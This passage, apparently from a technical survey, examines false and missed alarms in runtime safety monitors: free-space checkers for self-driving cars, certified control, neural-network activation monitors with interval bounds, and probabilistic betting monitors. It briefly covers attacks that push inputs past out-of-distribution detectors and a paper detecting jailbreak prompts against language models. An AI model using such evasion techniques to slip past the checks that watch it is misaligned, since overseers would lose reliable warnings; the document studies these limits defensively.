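Now suppose that the checker keeps a margin of 0.5 m from each van instead of 0.3 m. The gap in its free space shrinks to 1.8 m, but the car is 1.9 m wide. The commander's plan through the gap is safe, but no path through the gap lies in both free spaces. Neither computer has a fault, but the checker's margin is larger than safety requires.

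The SAL code shows how the model treats this situation. Let p be the ideal plan and M the checker's free space. In the model with the exchange, a healthy commander must choose its output x from the set

$$\{x : (x = p \,\wedge\, \text{accepted}(x, M)) \,\vee\, (\text{checker faulty} \,\wedge\, (x = \text{empty} \,\vee\, x \neq p))\}$$

where "checker faulty" refers to the checker's perception. If that is healthy, only the first part of the condition can be true. The commander must then produce the ideal plan, and the checker must accept it. At the narrow gap, the checker does not accept the ideal plan, so the set is empty. A SAL transition that has to choose from an empty set can't take place. The only transition left is the one that marks the commander as faulty, and the final lemma applies only to healthy commanders.

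The model therefore excludes the narrow gap by counting it as a commander fault, although the commander did nothing wrong. The paper also states in words the assumption that if the commander can't find a plan that fits both free spaces, one of the two must be faulty. That would be true if the checker's free space always had room for a good plan, but the proof doesn't establish this.

A real commander would probably stop in front of the vans. The checker would accept this plan because it lies in both free spaces, and the car would wait at a gap it could have driven through. The model counts even this sensible response as a fault because it differs from the ideal plan. It also counts as a fault every detour a healthy commander makes to allow for a healthy checker's wider margins, including the slight shift towards the middle that solved the problem at the 0.3 m margin.

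Mehmed and colleagues say they translated the strong assumption of the first proof into an additional function of the commander. In the code, that function requires the healthy commander's ideal plan to always pass the check. The absence of false alarms between healthy components then follows directly from the definition of "healthy", and k-induction adds little to the proof.

The argument based on the intersection of the two free spaces is better evidence for the design than the SAL proof. It shows that the checker accepts every plan the commander makes inside both spaces, even if the plan is not ideal. But it does not show that the commander can always find a good plan.

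To show that, engineers would have to limit the difference between the two free spaces. If the checker's margin is never more than d wider than the commander's on either side, the car can use any gap in which the commander's free space is at least 2d wider than the car. With a commander margin of 0.1 m and a checker margin of 0.5 m, d is 0.4 m, so the commander's free space must be at least 2.7 m wide, but between the vans it is only 2.6 m. If the checker's margin were 0.3 m, 2.3 m would be enough. This calculation needs a firm bound on how differently two perception systems can represent the same obstacle, which is hard to obtain when either of them has learned from data.

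### A detour instead of a veto

The exchange also changes how the car responds when the checker's sensors report an obstacle that doesn't exist. Suppose a radar reflection puts a false obstacle in the checker's data, 80 m ahead in the car's lane. Without the exchange, the commander plans to drive straight on, the checker rejects the plan, and the backup system takes over. With it, the commander plans to change lanes or slow down, and the checker accepts the plan.

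The checker now raises no false alarm, but the car still reacts to an obstacle that isn't there, which is as needless as the veto would have been. The reaction is usually less risky than a veto, because the commander can change lanes when the next lane is free or brake gently enough for the driver behind. But if the false obstacle appears only 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the commander itself may have to swerve or brake hard.

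Counting only rejected plans would therefore make the exchange look better than it is. A fairer test would also calculate the plan the commander would have chosen from its own free space, and count how often the exchange forces a needless detour or stop.

A later thesis by Mehmed, *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems*, describes the exchange more modestly as a concept for reducing the rate of false positives. It also reports a prototype of the monitoring method on a computer platform suitable for cars, and plans for an industrial project.

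False obstacles are a practical problem for monitors with their own sensors. *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a monitor with a dedicated sensor for the blind spots close to a self-driving car. An earlier version reacted quickly but was oversensitive and often braked without cause. A separate sensor can detect hazards that the main sensors miss, but it can also make errors that they would not, and the monitor may act on those errors.

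### Certified control

In certified control, information flows the other way. The main controller, which corresponds to the commander, has to give the monitor evidence that its plan is safe, and the monitor does not interpret the road at all.

Jackson and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that a monitor with its own perception can prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions, intervene only when necessary, and still be simple enough to verify. They argue that avoiding both false and missed alarms takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

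They use snow to illustrate the problem. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the distance to whatever each of its beams hits, and in a snowstorm many beams hit snowflakes. Suppose a simple monitor brakes whenever at least 10 percent of the beams hit something nearby. It may brake for heavy snow on an empty road, yet miss a motorcycle that blocks only 5 percent of the beams. A filter that recognises snowflakes would help, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

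Certified control leaves the filtering to the controller. With each proposed action, the controller submits a certificate that contains selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. The sensors are supposed to sign their readings cryptographically, so that the controller can choose which readings to submit but can't invent any. (The experiments with the laser scanner did not yet include these signatures.)

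To drive straight on, the controller submits laser readings from across the lane ahead. A beam that travels 40 m before hitting something shows that the line up to that point is clear. The monitor accepts the certificate if it passes these checks:

- Every reading is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The readings extend across the whole lane, from side to side and from top to bottom.
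- The gaps between neighbouring readings are no larger than a fixed limit.

The safety proof relies on the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most δ apart and cover it from end to end, every segment longer than δ contains at least one of them. An obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the permitted gaps therefore blocks at least one of the submitted beams. That beam's reading is too short, so the monitor rejects the certificate.

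Jackson and colleagues prove the fact about segments by hand and also check it with an automatic prover for up to about 100 points. They can also prove by hand that the monitor's code performs the checks correctly, because the code is only 32 lines long. The controller has 2,162 lines, even though its snow filtering is basic and it uses no machine learning.

The theorem rules out missed alarms for obstacles above a certain size, which increases with distance, provided that the sensor readings are correct. An earlier paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, also called *Certified Control*, describes one setting in which an accepted certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m. At 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph, it rules out only obstacles at least 90 cm wide, which includes cars but not motorcycles.

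Any plan the monitor accepts is safe in the sense just described. But the theorem does not show that the monitor accepts a certificate whenever the road is clear, so it may also reject safe plans. The monitor follows a version of the possible-danger rule, because it intervenes unless the evidence excludes danger.

### When a safe action lacks evidence

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for these monitors. To test the laser certificate, the team dropped paper confetti, as simulated snow, in front of a one-tenth-scale model car. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor correctly accepted the certificate. When the team made the controller filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate because of the gap. Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from the project,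 describes these experiments as "two data points" on either side of the boundary between accepting and intervening. They show that the monitor can make both decisions correctly, but they don't measure how often it makes mistakes.

A test with a camera did produce false alarms. The controller submits a certificate made up of an image and the positions of the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and matched to bright edges in the image. Jackson and colleagues tested this on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The monitor caught several real mistakes, but it also rejected a badly faded line and had trouble when cars queuing at traffic lights hid the lines. They don't say how many images these cases affected.

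Evidence can be missing because the controller made a mistake. If its snow filter removes too many points, the certificate has holes, and if it removes too few, some readings are too close. The monitor rejects the certificate in both cases, even on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that intervening is a problem when the intervention is risky.

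At other times, no controller could supply the evidence. In a whiteout, too few beams get through the snow. A harmless paper bag blocks the same beams as a falling rock, so it leaves the same gap in the certificate. The team's reply about the faded line is that the monitor only shows how little evidence the car had for its lane. A designer willing to rely on faded lines can relax the requirements, but the monitor will then also accept weaker evidence for false lines.

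The sensor can also cause the monitor to reject a safe plan. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues extend the certificate so that the controller must also divide the scene into separate objects. The monitor then checks, among other things, that the laser points of each object lie close together and move at similar speeds. When a surface is at a steep angle to the beams, neighbouring beams may hit it at very different distances, so a check can fail even though the points belong to a single object. Guajardo and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of laser data, because the readings don't show whether the surface continues between the points. Their checks also don't account for sensor noise or missing readings.

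Finally, the evidence can arrive too late. In one version of the camera system, the monitor triggers a stop if it receives no certificate for 0.8 seconds, so a delayed message can stop the car on a clear road.

Some of these false alarms are avoidable. The monitor currently judges each certificate separately, but Jackson and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over successive images, so that a car briefly hiding a lane line wouldn't have to cause a rejection. The controller can also run the monitor's checks before submitting a certificate. Richmond already uses the rule about gaps to select points, which reduces a certificate from more than 25,000 points to about 70 and the monitor's computing time from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds. If the controller finds that its evidence is too weak, it could slow the car, since a shorter stopping distance requires evidence about less of the road. As with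 the free-space exchange, the car would then avoid a rejection by driving more cautiously than necessary.

*Planning to Stop* (2026) separates proposing and checking in the same way for robots that are not round, whose orientation matters in tight spaces. Its safety guarantee covers a finite sequence of movements and holds for a real robot only under further conditions, including that the controller executes the certified movements. A contingency brake lets the robot abort safely, but reaching the goal requires a separate condition, so a robot can satisfy the safety guarantee by stopping early even if it could have safely continued.

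### When the commander keeps learning

Developers often retrain the neural networks in a self-driving car while leaving the monitor unchanged. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) uses a simulation to show why engineers can go wrong if they test the monitor once and rely on the results for every later version of the car.

Their controller was a single neural network that drove a car through a simulated city. They saved five versions of it during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic. The monitor used a laser scanner and no machine learning. It triggered emergency braking when it calculated that an obstacle was too close. They recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with it on to find out which crashes it could prevent.

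These are the results for the second and fifth versions of the controller in traffic with twice the default number of vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevents | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| False alarms per harmless time step | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Training made the controller safer on its own but made the car with its monitor less safe. The controller had learned to avoid many of the dangerous situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for the monitor. With the default amount of traffic, the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell even further between these versions, from 76 to 57 percent.

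The false-alarm rate also depended on the controller. In the heavier traffic, it rose from 0.4 percent with the controller's first version to 0.8 percent with the fifth, although the monitor was the same. At ten time steps a second, 0.8 percent is an average of one false alarm every 12.5 seconds, though the alarms may come in clusters. Terrosi and colleagues counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, so some of these may have been early warnings of real danger. In their simulation, false alarms could not cause crashes.

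The simulated car was far less safe than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues don't expect their numbers to apply elsewhere. They present the results as proof that the effect can occur, and conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller.

The free-space exchange is less vulnerable to false alarms from this problem, because the checker accepts every trajectory inside both free spaces, whichever version of the commander planned it. But a neural network that receives an area as input can still plan a path that leaves it. If a retrained commander plans a safe path that extends 5 cm beyond the checker's free space, the checker rejects it. To keep the guarantee, engineers would have to add a conventional program that tests each trajectory against the intersection of the two free spaces and replaces any that leave it, and prove that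 this program works.

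## What can be proved about a monitor that watches a neural network?

A neural network for images turns pixel values into a decision through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, which calculate numbers from those in the previous layer. In many networks, a neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. An activation monitor watches the numbers in one layer, usually close to the output, and raises an alarm when they fall outside what it recorded on the training data.

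The training data takes the place of the specification that such a network lacks, so the reference standard is similarity to training data.

### What the first monitors guarantee

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are on, meaning that their output is above zero. After training the network, they run the training images through it again and store the on-off pattern of each correctly classified image in a record for its class. If the network later classifies an image as a car, the monitor raises an alarm unless the image's pattern is in the record for cars.

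They call a report of an unseen pattern "always genuine", and the proof is one line long. The record contains every pattern from the correctly classified training images of that class, so a pattern missing from the record did not occur among them. This rules out false alarms only in the sense that every reported pattern is new, and the network may still have classified the image correctly.

A test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how much this matters. The monitor watched a layer of 40 neurons in a network that misread 119 of every 10,000 test digits. To reduce the number of alarms, the team also let the monitor accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in one or two neurons:

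| Neurons allowed to differ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Alarms where the network was wrong | Share of the network's mistakes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

All 766 alarms in the first row are correct according to the record, but 684 of them are false alarms if the test is whether the network misread the digit. Allowing two neurons to differ removes most of these false alarms, but the monitor then misses five out of six of the network's mistakes. On German traffic signs, a stop-sign monitor that watched 21 neurons raised an alarm on 33 percent of the images at first, and on 4.6 percent when it allowed three neurons to differ.

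Other monitors store ranges of neuron values. The monitor in *Outside the Box* (2019) records the smallest and largest value of every neuron in a layer for each class, and raises an alarm if any value is outside its range. Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron, so two neurons give a rectangle. *Outside the Box* proves that the monitor accepts every input used to build it. It also proves that false alarms stop once the ranges have "converged", meaning that further images of the known classes would no longer widen them. Engineers can't fully check this second condition, because a finite set of images can't establish that the ranges have converged.

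Ranges also help verify the network itself. In their 2023 overview, Cheng and colleagues describe a proof that the later layers never produce an unsafe output as long as the watched values stay inside the box. The monitor checks whether the values stay inside while the system runs. As with ModelPlex, an alarm then means only that the safety proof no longer applies.

### Why a small change in lighting triggers an alarm

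Every recorded range ends at a value that some training image produced. Suppose the darkest image of a road gave the lowest value for one neuron. If the camera photographs the same road in slightly dimmer light, the value may drop below the range, and the monitor then raises an alarm. On-off patterns have the same weakness, because a small change in the image can switch off a neuron whose value is just above zero.

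More training data makes false alarms rarer, but only slowly. If 10,000 training images and one new image come independently from the same source, the chance that the new image sets a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron is about 2 in 10,001. With 100 neurons, the chance that at least one leaves its range can be as high as 2 percent.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to choose the points a vehicle should drive through. A false alarm was a warning given while the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for, and nothing unusual had happened. Tiny changes in daylight caused some of these alarms. Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1 percent unacceptable for driving, and found that enlarging the record with more validation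 images was not enough to solve the problem.

Allowing a few neurons to differ doesn't reliably solve this problem either. If three neurons are just above zero, a tiny change in the image can switch off all three, which exceeds a tolerance of two and raises an alarm. Yet with the same tolerance, the monitor raises no alarm when a large change switches off two strongly active neurons. To rule out alarms caused by small changes, the designer has to calculate how far such changes can move each neuron's value.

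### Widening the record

Cheng does this calculation while building the monitor:

1. Choose a perturbation bound Δ and the layer at which it applies. This can be the image itself or any layer before the monitored one.
2. For each training image, calculate a lower and an upper bound on every monitored neuron. The bounds must hold however the values at the chosen layer change, as long as none changes by more than Δ.
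3. Store these bounds in the record in place of the single value that the training image produced.

There are infinitely many possible changes, so step 2 can't try them all. Cheng uses interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range and calculates the ranges layer by layer. If a layer computes y = Wx + b from inputs between x̲ and x̄, its outputs lie between

$$\underline{y} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{y} = W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b$$

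Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The smallest output comes from the smallest inputs where the weight is positive and the largest inputs where it is negative. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

A monitor that stores ranges gives each neuron a new range, from its lowest lower bound to its highest upper bound over all training images. A monitor that stores on-off patterns records a neuron as "on" if its lower bound is above the threshold, "off" if its upper bound is at or below the threshold, and "either value" otherwise, because the neuron could then end up on either side. The sequence "on, either, either, off" therefore stands for four patterns.

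Twenty such "either" entries stand for more than a million patterns but take up little memory. Cheng stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact way of representing large sets, and the diagram has no condition for those neurons. The extra work takes place before the monitor goes into use, and at run time the monitor looks up the actual values as before.

Cheng's Lemma 1 states what the widened record guarantees. Let gⱼ(v) be the j-th value that input v produces at the layer chosen in step 1, and let T be the set of training inputs. Then

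$$\text{alarm}(v) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is no } t \in T \text{ such that } |g_j(v) - g_j(t)| \le \Delta \text{ for all } j$$

Suppose every value in v is within Δ of the corresponding value in a training input t. The bounds calculated for t cover every such change, so each monitored neuron has a value between its bounds for t. The record includes those bounds, so the monitor raises no alarm. If it does raise an alarm, v must differ from every training input by more than Δ in at least one value.

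The proof makes no assumption about what the network has learned, so it would hold equally well for a network with random weights, which could not recognise anything.

### An example with one neuron

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, and one monitored neuron that computes max(0, 2x − y). The training inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 1), for which the neuron outputs 1 and 3. The plain monitor therefore accepts any output in the range [1, 3].

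Suppose each input can vary by up to Δ = 0.1. Around (1, 1), both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the neuron's value is at least 2 · 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7 and at most 2 · 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The same calculation for (2, 1) gives values from 2.7 to 3.3. The widened monitor accepts every value from the lowest bound, 0.7, to the highest, 3.3.

| New input | Neuron's value | Plain monitor | Widened monitor | Within 0.1 of a training input? |
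|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 1.05) | 0.85 | alarm | silent | yes |
| (0.85, 1.15) | 0.55 | alarm | alarm | no |
| (0, −2) | 2 | silent | silent | no |

The first input differs from (1, 1) by only 0.05 in each value, and widening removes the alarm. A fixed margin of 0.1 around the plain range would not have removed it, because the range would extend only to [0.9, 3.1]. Changing both inputs by 0.1 can change the neuron's output by 0.3, and interval propagation accounts for this.

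The input (0.85, 1.15) differs from (1, 1) by 0.15 in each value, slightly more than Δ. The lemma doesn't cover this input, so the monitor could raise an alarm even if the difference is harmless.

The input (0, −2) is far from both training inputs, but neither monitor raises an alarm. The lemma applies only when a monitor raises an alarm, so we can't use it to conclude anything about an input that doesn't trigger one. Even (1000, 1998) would raise no alarm, because it gives a value of 2. Watching more neurons makes such coincidences rarer. But if a layer has fewer neurons than the image has pixel values, some different images will always produce the same values in that layer.

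Cheng also describes a finer record that uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four intervals. In the example, the designer could divide the neuron's values at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. All values reachable from (1, 1) are then in the second interval, and those reachable from (2, 1) are in the fourth. The input (0, −2) gives the value 2, which is in the third interval, so the monitor would raise an alarm there and the lemma would still hold.

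### How loose bounds make a monitor too quiet

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the results of interval propagation as "sound, if generally loose". The computed ranges always contain the true values, but they may also contain values that can't occur. Suppose two neurons copy an input between 0.9 and 1.1, and a third neuron subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation treats the copies as independent, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

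*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses the same calculation to detect prompts that try to get round a language model's safety training. The paper calls the bounds exact because its model is linear. But subtracting one copy of a value from another is also linear, so linearity alone doesn't make the bounds exact when a later step combines values that depend on the same input.

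Cheng's lemma still holds with loose bounds, but they lead to missed alarms, as enlarged sets do in fault detection. The bounds can become looser with every layer, so a deep network may end up with ranges so wide that nothing falls outside them.

If the bounds are too loose when someone tries to prove a network safe, the proof fails and they notice the problem. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) gives an example with a network that analyses a standard test model of a power grid. When the inputs could change by up to 2 percent of their range, a verification tool proved the required property for 54.5 percent of the grid's nodes. At 5 percent the share fell to 2.2 percent, and at 10 percent it was zero, even though the tool uses a more precise method than intervals. If an engineer built a monitor from similarly loose bounds, it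 would stop raising alarms, and there would be no failed proof to reveal the problem.

The designer can tighten the bounds by applying Δ at a later layer, so that the ranges pass through fewer layers. The guarantee is then about closeness in that layer's values, which are harder to relate to a change in lighting. Cheng's construction also works with methods more precise than intervals. According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), linear approximations usually give tighter bounds, while interval propagation applies to more kinds of network. Both need a special training objective to keep the output bounds tight.

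Rounding causes the opposite problem: it can make the calculated bounds too narrow. Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that if a network's computer may add numbers in any order, bounds calculated with one order can fail to contain the result of another. A graphics processor in a car may produce a value slightly outside the range that a different computer calculated. For a plain record, this could cause an alarm even on a training image. A small extra margin prevents this if the designer has a limit on the rounding error.

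### The race-track test

Cheng tested the widened record on the race track. The best ordinary monitor raised a false alarm on 0.62 percent of images from within the operational design domain, and widening reduced this to 0.125 percent. The detection rate for situations missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same. At ten images a second, the average time between false alarms would rise from 16 to 80 seconds.

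The lemma does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of zero here, because the test counted every warning within the operational design domain as false, while the lemma excludes only warnings about images within Δ of a training image. The training data contains a finite number of images, and an ordinary view of the track can differ from all of them by more than Δ. If the bounds were correct, every remaining false alarm came from such an image.

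A larger Δ would cover more of these images, but it would also widen the record. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any warnings, which made them almost useless. The paper doesn't explain why, though a record that is too wide would have this effect.

Cheng calls the test preliminary and doesn't report the value of Δ, the network size or exact detection rates. The result suggests widening can remove most false alarms without much loss of detection. An engineer couldn't use it to choose Δ or to tell whether the method would work as well on a public road.

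### One box or many

In the one-neuron example, no training input, even slightly changed, produces a value between 1.3 and 2.7. The widened monitor accepts values in this gap only because it stores a single range. With many neurons, such gaps can make up most of a box.

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) study monitors that sort the training data into clusters and draw a box around each one. To measure how much empty space a single box around all the data would include, they divide that box into cells and count how many the smaller boxes touch. In an example with five data points, two boxes touch 7 of 25 cells. The other 18 contain no data, but a monitor with one box would accept inputs that fall in them.

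A monitor with several boxes detects more unfamiliar inputs but may raise more false alarms. In the one-neuron example, a monitor with the ranges [0.7, 1.3] and [2.7, 3.3] raises an alarm at (0, −2). It also raises one at (1.5, 1), halfway between the two training inputs, where the network may work well. Cheng's lemma still holds for this monitor because each training input's bounds lie within one range.

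Many monitors keep separate boxes for each class. A tiny change to an image can alter the network's decision, say from "car" to "lorry". The monitor would then check the boxes for lorries and might raise an alarm, even though the values are still inside a box for cars. To preserve the guarantee, the designer has to add each training image's bounds to the record of every class that the network might choose within Δ. Cheng avoids the problem by using one record for all the training data.

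Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the training inputs that the network classified wrongly. If a new input falls only into boxes for correct decisions, the monitor accepts it. If it falls into boxes of both kinds, the monitor labels it "uncertain". In all other cases, the monitor rejects it. A training input that the network classified correctly is always inside a box for correct decisions, so the monitor may label it uncertain but never rejects it.

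*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-box monitors to much larger networks. Many image networks contain convolutional layers, which measure how strongly a feature, such as an edge, appears at each position in the image. A monitor that watched every position would react whenever an object moved. The detector therefore records three numbers for each feature: the lowest and highest response in the image, and the share of positions where the response is positive. The number of boxes per class is roughly the square root of the number of training images in that class, or about 70 boxes for 5,000 images.

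Their detector also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. One version of the score counts how many values are outside their ranges, using the box with the fewest violations. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold. The following table gives the false-alarm rate on familiar images when the threshold is set to detect 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones:

| Training images | Network | False alarms, very different unfamiliar images | False alarms, similar-looking unfamiliar images |
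|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet-18 | 20.1% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-18 | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | ResNet-50 | 22.4% | 66.2% |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have about 11 and 26 million parameters. The false-alarm rates are far higher than on Cheng's race track, but they can't be compared directly, because a designer could lower them by accepting less than 95 percent detection. The detector is competitive with other current methods and also works on transformers, a newer type of network. Yahiaoui and colleagues evaluate it by experiment, without a perturbation bound Δ.

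The table shows the version that combines the scores for all classes, weighting each by the probability that the network assigns to it. On ImageNet-1K, this reduces the false-alarm rate for very different images from 34.8 to 22.4 percent, but it no longer guarantees that training images raise no alarm. A training image of a car is inside a box for cars, so its score for that class is zero. But if the network also assigns some probability to a lorry, violations of the lorry boxes add to the total and can push it over the threshold.

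### Which error does a certificate exclude?

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, distinguish two attacks that slightly change an image to fool a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One makes a familiar image look unfamiliar and causes a false alarm, while the other makes an unfamiliar image look familiar and causes a missed alarm. They find that some earlier detectors withstand one attack but are vulnerable to the other.

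Cheng's widened record rules out false alarms within Δ of the training inputs. Interval propagation can also rule out a missed alarm for a particular unfamiliar input. Suppose the one-neuron monitor raises an alarm at (0, 0), where the neuron outputs 0. If both inputs can change by up to 0.1, the output stays between 0 and 0.3, which is outside the accepted range [0.7, 3.3], so no such change can silence the alarm. At (0.3, 0) the output is 0.6 and the alarm also sounds, but a change to (0.4, −0.1) raises the output to 0.9 and silences it. Widening the record therefore prevents false alarms on more of the familiar inputs but guarantees an alarm on fewer unfamiliar ones.

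Stoica and colleagues designed a detector to resist both attacks. It makes many copies of the image with random noise added, scores each copy for familiarity and takes the median, which a few extreme scores can't move far. It also checks how much the scores vary, because they tend to vary more for unfamiliar images. In tests, the detector beat earlier ones by up to 40 points on a 100-point measure of how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The tests covered only particular attacks, so a stronger attack might still cause either error.

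A certificate against one error can remain valid while the other error becomes almost certain. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a detector that keeps learning during operation, with a certificate that unfamiliar inputs can't push its false-alarm rate above a set limit, however an attacker chooses them. In a stress test, the attacker moved each unfamiliar input part of the way towards the most similar familiar example, as measured by the network's internal values:

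| How far the attacker moved each input | Average false-alarm rate | Unfamiliar inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| a quarter of the way | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| half of the way | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| three quarters of the way | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The false-alarm rate fell slightly while detection collapsed. The detector had already lost almost two thirds of its detections when inputs had moved a quarter of the way, before the three-quarter point, where an alarm may no longer be warranted.

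*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that finds activation patterns and tries to prove that the network assigns the same class to every input with a given pattern. The patterns are also used at run time to predict whether an output is correct. The proof can guarantee that the network always outputs "car" for a certain pattern, but not that the input shows a car, so it rules out neither false nor missed alarms about the network's mistakes.

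An activation monitor may be only one of several. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a camera-based aircraft landing system with three monitors in a row. The first checks the operating conditions, the second checks image properties such as brightness against intervals learned from the training data, and the third uses boxes around the network's internal values. Suppose the second monitor's intervals leave out the most extreme 1 percent of training images for each of its four properties. That monitor could then raise an alarm on up to 4 percent of the training images, even if the box monitor provably accepts them all.

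## What can be guaranteed when the evidence is random?

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their monitor with a robot that climbs a hill. The robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops at distance 1. Each step takes it 0.01 closer or, if it slips, 0.01 further away. A healthy robot slips with probability 1/4, so it gets 0.005 closer per step on average. On a bad slope it slips more often.

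If no step may change the distance by more than 0.01, a single step of 0.02 proves a violation, so a monitor can check this requirement without ever raising a false alarm. But if the robot must get 0.005 closer on average, a monitor has a false-alarm rate of zero only if it never raises an alarm, because a healthy robot, like the random a, b machine, can produce any misleading sequence by chance.

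The rate can therefore be zero only if the monitor waits for something that a healthy system cannot do. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, draw the same line. Their monitor checks whether a real environment still matches a probabilistic model. An outcome that is impossible under the model justifies an alarm at once, and for all other evidence they only bound the probability of a false alarm. (Van der Maas and Junges could prove a rate of zero for a random system because they judged alarms by a risk threshold, and the readings alone determine the risk.)

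For the hill robot, an alarm is correct if the robot's average progress has been below the required level at some step, and false otherwise. We assume the monitor receives the correct distance after every step.

### Certificates that hold on average

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its current value. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state whose value is a supermartingale as the system runs. For the robot, the certificate is the distance to the target. This distance has to fall by 9 in total and falls by 0.005 per step on average, so a healthy robot takes 1,800 steps on average to arrive.

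A barrier certificate proves safety instead. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, it is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B does not rise on average from one step to the next.

If B is 0.16 at the start, the system enters an unsafe state with probability at most 16 percent, however long it runs. A higher probability would push the average of B above 0.16, because B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

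In one of the paper's test systems, the state is a number x, which is unsafe at 1 or above and at −1 or below. Each step multiplies x by 1 − x² and by a random number between −1 and 2. The random number's square averages 1, so x² does not rise on average, which makes it a barrier certificate. A run that starts at x = 0.4 therefore stays safe with probability at least 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent.

Engineers derive such certificates from a model or train them on data, so the certificates can be invalid if the real hill is steeper than the modelled one.

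### Betting against a healthy robot

The monitor keeps an account of imaginary money, which starts at 1. Before each step it bets part of the money on a slip, at odds that are fair if the robot is healthy. If it stakes a fraction λ of its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1 + (3/4)λ and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − (1/4)λ. With a stake of 0.5, the factors are 1.375 and 0.875, and for a healthy robot the expected factor is

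$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1.375 + \tfrac34 \cdot 0.875 = 1$$

so the monitor can't expect to gain anything. If the robot slips half the time, the expected factor is 1.125 and the wealth tends to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability that the designer accepts.

The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If Mₙ is the wealth after n steps, and the robot is healthy, then

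$$\mathbb{P}(\exists n : M_n \ge 1/\delta) \le \delta$$

Suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ. This doesn't affect whether an alarm occurs, and the expected wealth is still at most 1 after any number of steps. Let p be the probability that an alarm has occurred by step n. Runs with an alarm contribute at least p/δ to the expected wealth, so p/δ is at most 1 and p is at most δ. The bound doesn't depend on n, so it also holds for a run of unlimited length.

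For δ = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. Fourteen slips in a row from the start bring the wealth to 86, and a fifteenth brings it to 119. A healthy robot slips fifteen times in a row with a probability of about one in a billion. Many other sequences also reach 100, but by Ville's inequality, the probability that a healthy robot ever triggers the alarm is at most 1 percent.

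### Choosing the bets

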